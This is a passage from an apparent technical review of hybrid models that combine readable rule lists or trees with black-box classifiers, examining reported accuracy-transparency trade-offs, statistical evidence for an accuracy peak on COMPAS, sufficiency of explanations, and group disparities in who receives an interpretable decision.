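The test set has about 40,700 people, so each accuracy has a standard error (the typical chance error from testing on a sample) of about 0.2 percentage points. Hybrid Rule Set is behind on both accuracy and transparency. The other three are too close to rank, especially because Ferry and colleagues picked these examples by their test accuracy.

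Frost and colleagues tested their greedy rule lists on 13 data sets, with ten random splits of each. They report an average accuracy loss of 0.2 points and an average transparency of 68.6%. The rounded accuracies for the individual data sets give an average loss of 0.3 points. The loss is small largely because they added rules only while the validation loss stayed within 0.5 points. The test loss exceeded that limit on only two data sets.

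The share of people the rules could cover within the limit is more informative. It was 12% for heart disease, 63% for diabetes, 90% for Adult and 99.9% for COMPAS. On COMPAS, 15 rules replaced a neural network for almost everyone, with an accuracy of 66.6% against the network's 66.8%. This supports Rudin's view that the task doesn't need a black box.

This design can't find a peak in accuracy, though. If accuracy were highest with three rules, the procedure would keep adding rules until the hybrid was about half a point worse than the black box.

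Heile and colleagues set a harder test by tuning XGBoost for up to 12 hours on each of five splits of 25 data sets. When their Multistage Defer Trees could send at most 25% of test records to XGBoost, the hybrids were nearly as accurate as XGBoost alone. Over the 17 data sets in their main table, XGBoost was more accurate by a median of 0.1 percentage points and a mean of 0.4. Nearly half of that mean comes from one data set, RL, where the hybrid reached 79.7% and XGBoost 82.8%.

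With about 40% deferral, the hybrids came within 2 points of XGBoost on all 25 data sets. The average accuracy of a single tree that never defers was also within 2 points of XGBoost's on 17 of them, so only the other eight needed deferral to get that close. On one of these, a wine-quality data set, a single tree reached 83.4%, a hybrid that deferred 20% of records reached 87.9%, and XGBoost reached 88.6%.

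Heile and colleagues also found that no earlier hybrid method could come within 2 points on every data set without deferring most inputs. Their comparison put HybridCORELS at some disadvantage, because its software required the XGBoost fallback to use the same yes-or-no features as the rules, and because they gave each rule search ten minutes instead of the hour that Ferry and colleagues allowed.

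### The same data can give different curves

The accuracy lost at a given transparency depends on the interpretable part as well as on the data. Three of the studies used Spambase, a set of 4,601 e-mails that a model has to sort into spam and other mail:

| Study | Interpretable part | Transparency | Hybrid's accuracy | Black box's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues | One CART tree | 80% | 83.0% | 94.7% |
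| Heile and colleagues | A sequence of trees | 81% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Frost and colleagues | A list of 20 rules | 91% | 94.4% | 95.6% |

At about 80% transparency, the loss is nearly 12 points in one study and 0.3 points in another. In the experiment shown here, Schwartz and colleagues made two choices that limit what a tree can express. They reduced each numerical feature to whether it was above or below its median, to suit their exact search, and they penalised each leaf as heavily as errors on 1% of the records.

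In a separate comparison, they gave trees the original numbers and tuned them more carefully. Over ten splits of Spambase, the trees and Frost and colleagues' rule lists differed by about half a point or less in average accuracy across transparency levels. On the four data sets with more than 10,000 records, they differed by at most 0.4 points. A steep fall in accuracy may therefore be due to crude rules rather than a task that needs a black box.

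The choice of baseline also matters, as a bird-identification experiment by Schwartz and colleagues shows. The task, CUB-200, is to name the species in a photograph from 200 possibilities. One neural network estimates 112 readable concepts, such as whether the bill is black. A decision tree of depth 8 then either names the species from those concepts or defers to a second neural network, which works directly from the pixels.

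At 57% transparency, this hybrid was as accurate as a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the species from the same kind of concepts with a small neural network of about 60,000 parameters. It was less accurate than its own black box, a network that works from pixels. So a readable tree can replace the small network for over half of the photographs without losing accuracy relative to that weaker baseline. Even then, the tree's explanation starts from concepts estimated by an opaque network, and those estimates can be wrong.

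### The peak on COMPAS

Ferry and colleagues found that test accuracy on COMPAS peaked at an intermediate transparency, where the hybrid was more accurate than the black box alone. Their example is the three-rule hybrid with a random forest, which reached 68.1% accuracy at 42.7% transparency. They interpret the peak as the "sweet spot" their theory predicts.

They show the gain only as a curve and give no number for the forest alone. A COMPAS test split has about 1,230 people, so the standard error of a single accuracy is about 1.3 points. In the other studies, the black box's accuracy on COMPAS was 66.8% (Frost and colleagues), 67.6% (Heile and colleagues) and 68.8% (Schwartz and colleagues). These groups prepared the data differently, so none of these figures is a proper baseline for the 68.1%. But they vary by 2 points, which is probably more than the gain.

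A paired comparison is more precise. Both models make predictions for the same 1,230 people, and only people for whom those predictions differ can affect the gap in accuracy. Suppose the rules and the original forest disagree about 50 of the roughly 525 people in Ω, and the hybrid's forest agrees with the original everywhere else. If the two models were equally accurate, one would still typically lead by about √50, or seven people (0.6 points), by chance. The hybrid would need to lead by about 14 people (1.1 points) before chance became an unlikely explanation.

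Averaging over five splits reduces the noise, but less than averaging over five new samples would, because every split reuses the same 6,150 records. The training sets therefore overlap heavily, and many people appear in more than one test set.

The gain appeared mainly with HybridCORELS-Pre, and Ferry and colleagues did not see the same trend with the Post-Black-Box methods. This is a reason to doubt that transparency alone caused the gain. If rules help because they overfit less than a forest, they should help whether they are trained before or after the black box.

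HybridCORELS-Pre also retrains the black box for each set of rules, and Ferry and colleagues tuned each new one for 100 rounds. Over 12 transparency levels, that is 1,200 rounds for each kind of black box, compared with 100 for the version that the Post-Black-Box methods used. Some of the hybrids may have won because they had more chances to find a good forest.

Another possible explanation is that the forest's misleadingly low training errors led the Post-Black-Box methods to choose worse rules. Ferry and colleagues leave finding the cause to future work.

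Heile and colleagues found no gain from their hybrid on COMPAS. Averaged over five splits, a single tree reached 67.3%, the hybrid 66.9%, a random forest 67.4% and XGBoost 67.6%. These figures varied by about 0.7 to 1.2 points between splits, so the four models are practically tied. But the hybrid sent only about 12% of people to the black box, so this result doesn't test a transparency near 43%.

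### Other possible peaks

In Heile and colleagues' main table, the hybrid has a higher average accuracy than XGBoost on three data sets: Abalone, Aging and Pol. On Abalone and Aging, the selected hybrids sent no inputs to the black box, so the models that beat XGBoost were fully interpretable. The hybrid also beat XGBoost on two smaller data sets outside the main table, Coupon and Student, but a single tree beat both models there.

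Pol is the only one of the 25 data sets where a hybrid that defers some inputs was more accurate than both XGBoost and a single tree. The hybrid deferred 15% of records and reached 98.49% accuracy, against 98.45% for XGBoost and 97.23% for the tree. Its lead over XGBoost is four records in 10,000, smaller than the standard error of XGBoost's accuracy.

Schwartz and colleagues report results for 15 small and medium-sized data sets, with one train-test split of each. The black box was usually a random forest of 100 trees. The black boxes averaged 86.9% accuracy across the data sets. Depending on how the trees were grown, the hybrids averaged 85.2% to 86.1% with a minimum transparency of 25%, and 83.0% to 84.1% with a minimum of 75%. On average, accuracy fell as transparency rose, with no peak at an intermediate level.

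On seven of the 15 data sets, though, at least one hybrid that deferred some inputs beat the black box. Converting the percentages into numbers of test records shows how small the leads are:

| Task | Test records | Black box correct | Best hybrid correct | Hybrid's transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer recurrence | 86 | 62 | 65 | 61% to 74% |
| German credit | 300 | 224 | 227 | 46% |
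| Diabetes | 154 | 117 | 119 | 87% |
| Hepatitis survival | 47 | 38 | 40 | 66% |
| Credit-card approval | 207 | 174 | 175 | 47% to 78% |
| Heart disease | 54 | 44 | 45 | 20% |
| Malignant breast mass | 171 | 164 | 165 | 49% |

On the German credit data, accuracy is highest at an intermediate transparency, as the theory predicts. The black box classifies 224 people correctly, a hybrid with 46% transparency gets 227, and a fully transparent tree gets 221. But a lead of three people is weak evidence. Even if the hybrid and the black box disagreed about only those three people, one model would be right about all three a quarter of the time if the two were equally good. The table also shows the best result from four ways of growing trees and three minimum transparencies, which makes a small lead by chance more likely.

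Frost and colleagues used ten splits for two of these tasks, and their hybrids did not beat the black box on either. The hybrids reached 81.9% on heart disease, against 82.1% for the black box, and 75.6% on diabetes, against 75.9%. This is only a rough check, because the hybrids used rule lists instead of trees and the selection procedure accepted small losses in accuracy.

On an eighth data set, on thyroid disease, a tree that never defers beat the forest, with 93.9% accuracy to the forest's 92.6%. Only 6.1% of the records are positive, so a model that predicts "no disease" for everyone would also reach 93.9%.

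### What would settle the question?

A convincing test would need more test records than one COMPAS split provides. If two models disagree about 4% of people, as in the example above, a paired comparison needs about 3,200 test records for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one percentage point, and about 12,800 for half a point. Five-fold cross-validation would help on COMPAS because it uses each of the 6,150 people once to test a model that was not trained on them. Researchers would need to repeat it with different random divisions of the data, because a peak that depends on one division may not be real.

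Researchers would also have to choose the transparency level before looking at the test results. Suppose 12 hybrids at different levels are all exactly as accurate as the black box, and chance shifts each one's measured lead independently by about 0.6 points. The best of the 12 would then appear to be ahead by nearly one point on average. In practice, neighbouring levels share many rules and their results tend to rise and fall together, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still bias the results towards showing a peak. Choosing one level on validation data and testing only that hybrid avoids the problem.

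For a fair comparison, the black box should also get as many rounds of tuning as all the hybrids combined, including settings that limit overfitting, such as shallower trees or larger leaves. If a more restricted forest improves as much as the hybrid does, the rules offer no special protection against overfitting. The fully interpretable model should be tuned just as carefully, because an intermediate level of transparency is optimal only if it beats both extremes.

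For Pre-Black-Box hybrids, researchers could also divide any lead over the original black box into two parts:

- the extra people whom the rules get right inside Ω, compared with the original black box, and
- the extra people whom the retrained black box gets right outside Ω, compared with the original.

If a hybrid classifies 12 more people correctly than the black box, and ten of them are outside Ω, most of the gain comes from retraining. The argument that rules act as regularisation applies to the people inside Ω.

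Finally, the test should vary the amount of training data. Ferry and colleagues reported a peak on COMPAS, with about 3,700 training records, but not on Adult, with 29,300, or ACS Employment, with 122,000. This fits the idea that rules help by limiting overfitting, because a black box overfits less with more data. But the three data sets also differ in how predictable their outcomes are, and chance peaks are more common in small test sets.

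ACS Employment is large enough to separate these explanations. Researchers could train hybrids and black boxes on several random samples each of 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 people, and test them all on the same 40,700 others. If a hybrid and a black box disagreed on 4% of the test set, the standard error in their accuracy difference due to test sampling would be only 0.1 percentage points. If rules reduce overfitting, the best hybrid's lead over the black box should shrink as the training samples grow.

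## Who gets an interpretable decision, and what does it tell them?

People whose inputs fall in Ω get a readable reason for the decision about them, whatever the hybrid's accuracy. How informative that reason is depends on the gate, and some groups may get a reason far more often than others.

### Sufficient explanations

Suppose a bank refuses a loan and explains that the applicant's income is below $20,000. Frost and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if everyone who meets its conditions gets the same decision. This one is sufficient if the bank refuses every applicant who earns less than $20,000. If someone who earns $10,000 gets a loan, income can't be the whole reason for the refusal.

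The term "sufficiency" comes from *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022), which distinguishes it from consistency. An explanation is consistent if everyone who receives it gets the same decision. Sufficiency requires this of everyone who meets the explanation's conditions, including people who receive a different explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues measure both as probabilities, so an explanation's sufficiency is the chance that a random person who meets its conditions gets the decision it was given to justify.

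With a separate gate, an explanation can be consistent without being sufficient. Suppose 1,000 applicants have incomes below $20,000 and the gate is a neural network. It sends 700 of them to a readable model, which refuses them all because of their income. The other 300 go to the black box, which refuses 240 and approves 60. Everyone who receives the explanation is refused, so its consistency is 100%. But only 940 of the 1,000 applicants with incomes below $20,000 are refused, so its sufficiency is 94%. The 700 were refused partly because the gate sent them to the readable model, and they can't read the gate.

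If the income rule is the gate and comes first, no applicant with an income below $20,000 reaches the black box, so sufficiency is 100%. An explainer such as Anchors can't guarantee this, because the rule it finds only usually agrees with the black box.

A sufficient explanation can accompany a wrong prediction. In Pan and colleagues' delinquency list, the rule for boys who have tried smoking gives everyone it covers the same prediction, which is wrong for 34% of them. The explanation also doesn't tell a refused applicant how to get a loan. The applicant's income must rise above $20,000, but the next rule or the black box may still refuse the application.

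### Rules that did not match

In a rule list, the rule that matches may be only part of the reason for a decision. Suppose the bank's second rule approves anyone who has worked for the same employer for ten years. An applicant approved by that rule must also have an income of at least $20,000, because the first rule refuses anyone with less. Frost and colleagues therefore define the explanation as all the conditions tested, from the top of the list through the rule that matches.

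Such explanations can be long. On a set of credit data, their lists had 28 rules with up to two conditions each, so an explanation from the last rule could include 56 conditions. There are ways to shorten it without losing sufficiency:

- Failing one condition is enough to fail a rule, so the explanation can name one failed condition for each earlier rule. That leaves at most 29 conditions.
- It can leave out earlier rules that nobody could match together with the final one. The three COMPAS rules require no prior crimes, more than five, and one to three, so they never overlap. Maria needs only the third rule.
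- It can leave out earlier rules with the same label, since matching one of them would lead to the same decision.

In a one-sided list, where every rule has the same label, the matching rule is always enough to explain the decision. One of Ferry and colleagues' examples predicts re-offence for men aged 18 to 22, and otherwise for anyone with more than three prior crimes. A man of 20 with five prior crimes matches both rules, and either one fully explains the prediction. But a one-sided list can't explain the opposite decision. If a bank refuses 30% of applicants and its rules only produce refusals, transparency can't exceed 30%.

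### Which hybrids guarantee sufficiency?

Frost and colleagues compare their method with seven earlier works and credit only one, by Wang and Lin, with sufficiency. They say most of the others use a gate that could send two people with the same explanation to different models.

This is a fair description of Ismail and colleagues' hybrid, whose gate can be a neural network. Companion Rule List also lacks sufficiency if users choose between the rule and the black box separately for each input, as Pan and colleagues intend, because two people who meet the same conditions can get different decisions.

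Frost and colleagues compare other rule-based hybrids inconsistently. Wang's paper and the later one by Wang and Lin describe the same Hybrid Rule Set, which applies positive rules, then negative rules, then the black box, but Frost and colleagues credit only the later paper with sufficiency. They don't credit Ferry and colleagues' work with it, although HybridCORELS produces an ordered list of rules followed by a black box, as Frost and colleagues' own method does. This may be because Ferry and colleagues' general definition allows any gate, even though their algorithms use the rules as the gate.

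The answer also depends on what counts as the explanation:

| Hybrid | Is the matching rule alone always sufficient? | Are all the tested conditions always sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Frost and colleagues' lists | Only if one-sided | Yes |
| HybridCORELS | Only if one-sided | Yes |
| Hybrid Rule Set | Only for positive rules | Yes |
| Companion Rule List, same cut-off for everyone | Only if one-sided | Yes |
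| Companion Rule List, user chooses each time | No | No |
| Readable model with a neural-network gate | No | No |

The condition "only if one-sided" is slightly too strict, since lists without overlaps, such as the COMPAS list, also qualify. But on either definition, HybridCORELS does as well as Frost and colleagues' lists.

### Unequal access to explanations

Even if every explanation is sufficient, the rules may cover one group much more than another. Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure this with Interpretability Coverage Disparity. They calculate the share of each group's members who fall in Ω, then subtract the lowest share from the highest.

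Suppose a hybrid makes decisions about 600 people in group A and 400 in group B. Its rules cover 420 people in A, or 70%, and 120 in B, or 30%. The disparity is 0.40, and overall transparency is 54%. The disparity does not depend on the predictions, so it would be the same if every decision were correct.

The three-rule COMPAS hybrid shows how a gap can arise. It sends everyone under 24 to the random forest, but sends people over 30 there only if they have more than three prior crimes.

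#### How large can the gap be?

At a transparency of 0, no group has any coverage, and at 1, every group has full coverage. The disparity is therefore zero at both ends. In between, it is largest when the rules cover as much of one group as possible before covering anyone in the other. This gives the following limits for two groups:

| Transparency | Largest gap, equal groups | Largest gap, one group is 10% of people |
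|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

High transparency doesn't protect a small minority. At 90%, the rules could cover everyone in the majority and nobody in the minority.

Someone who chooses a transparency level based only on accuracy may pick one that allows a large gap between groups in the share of decisions that are interpretable. At the COMPAS hybrid's transparency level of 42.7%, the gap between two equally large groups could be as high as 0.85. Test accuracy doesn't reveal this gap, because it doesn't depend on which part of the hybrid makes a correct prediction.

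#### What the experiments found

Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured the actual gaps for Hybrid Rule Set, Companion Rule List and both versions of HybridCORELS. They used the COMPAS, Adult and ACS Employment datasets and compared groups by age, gender and race. For each method, they tried ten settings that affect transparency, and at each setting they trained one model on the original training data and 1,000 more on bootstrap samples (random resamples of the same records). They sorted the models into four ranges of transparency and, in each range, kept those whose training accuracy was within 1% of a reference model's.

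In several cases the disparity on test data came close to 1, so the rules covered nearly all of one group and almost none of another. The largest disparities occurred at transparencies between 0.25 and 0.75. On COMPAS, Hybrid Rule Set generally covered a smaller share of African-American defendants than of the other racial groups.

In 29 of the 36 combinations of method, data set and attribute, the gap followed a statistically significant bell-like pattern that peaked at intermediate transparency. With a tolerance of 5%, which kept more models, the number rose to 34. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since the gap has to be zero at both ends of the transparency range. The significance tests also treat the models as independent observations, although they all come from resamples of the same data. The size of the gaps is therefore more informative than the shape of the curve.

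#### Choosing among near-equivalent models

Models with nearly equal accuracy often had very different gaps, so it should be possible to choose a fairer one with little loss of accuracy. Jabbar Zare and colleagues tested this by limiting the gap in HybridCORELS. The limit works like the minimum transparency. If a list's gap is too large, the search can't store it as the new best, but it still explores longer versions of that list.

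Capping disparity at 0.05 on the training data reduced disparity on the test data for all three attributes. Accuracy changed little, and the lists were at most slightly longer. On COMPAS, with gender as the attribute, accuracy was stable even with a cap of 0.01.

The predictions themselves often became more even too. Jabbar Zare and colleagues compared the share of male and female re-offenders whom HybridCORELS-Post correctly predicted would re-offend. In the highest range of transparency, tightening the maximum disparity from 0.25 to 0.05 reduced the average difference between the genders from about 0.25 to 0.18. The improvement varied across data sets and levels of transparency.

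Limiting the disparity in coverage for one attribute at a time can miss disparities between combinations of attributes. Suppose there are equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men, and the rules cover all the younger women and older men but nobody else. Coverage is then 50% for each gender and each age group, so both disparities are zero, but older women and younger men never get an explanation.

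#### Arbitrary treatment of individuals

Near-equivalent models can also differ in whether their rules cover a particular person. Jabbar Zare and colleagues calculate the share f of these models whose rules cover the person, and define arbitrariness as 1 − 2|f − ½|. If 95% of the models cover someone, the arbitrariness is 0.1. If half do, it is 1, and whether the person gets a readable reason depends on which model the developer happens to use.

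Arbitrariness was also highest at intermediate transparency, and limiting the disparity between groups did not clearly reduce it. Some of this arbitrariness comes from comparing models whose transparency differs within the same range. Still, a person could lose their explanation when a hybrid is retrained on similar data, even if nothing about them has changed.

### Auditing covered and deferred cases

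Ferry and colleagues argue that higher transparency lets people understand, and "possibly certify", more of a model's predictions. HybridCORELS's certificate of optimality is different because it concerns only the training objective, so an optimal list may still contain a rule that a court or regulator would reject.

Inside Ω, an auditor can read every rule and see which features it uses. In the one-sided example above, the first rule obviously treats men and women differently. The auditor can then use held-out records to measure each rule's error rate, overall and for each group. This step is still necessary because a clear rule can be inaccurate.

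For deferred cases, the auditor has to test the black box from outside, for example by changing a person's recorded sex and checking whether the prediction changes. The auditor should also compute error rates on the deferred cases alone, since good results inside Ω can hide poor ones outside it. Estimating these rates becomes harder as transparency rises, because fewer cases are deferred. The COMPAS hybrid defers about 705 test cases. If the forest is wrong on about 35% of them, the standard error of that estimate is 1.8 percentage points. At 95% transparency, only about 62 test cases would remain and the standard error would be about 6 points, even before the auditor divides the cases into groups.

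Jabbar Zare and colleagues raise two further concerns about deferred cases, which they leave to future research. It may be harder to check whether small changes to the input could manipulate the prediction. People whose cases are deferred may also face greater privacy risks, because their data pass through both parts of the hybrid and an attacker could try to extract information from either.

### When everyone needs a reason

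The strongest objection to hybrids is that each person may be entitled to an explanation. Frost and colleagues accept this objection where regulators require explanations for everyone, but they defend hybrids where explaining only some decisions is acceptable and a fully interpretable model would be less accurate.

Wang and Lin suggest sending the remaining cases to a black box for the prediction and to an explainer for the reason. Everyone then gets an explanation, but the deferred group's explanations may not be sufficient, meaning that other people who meet the same conditions may get different predictions. An auditor could estimate how often this happens by finding such people and comparing their predictions. Dasgupta and colleagues show that this works only if explanations apply to enough people. An auditor couldn't check a refusal "because your credit utilization is exactly 34.12%"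 against other applicants if no one else has that figure.

Pan and colleagues propose letting users choose between the rules and the black box. With a Companion Rule List that covers every input, anyone who wants a rule-based decision can have one, possibly with lower accuracy. In their survey, younger participants chose rules more often than older ones, so access to explanations could still differ by age, though by choice. But a bank might refuse a loan to an applicant who chooses the rules and grant one to an applicant with the same record who chooses the black box. If the law requires the bank to give everyone a reason and to treat people who meet the same conditions equally, it would have to give up the hybrid and use the rules for every applicant.
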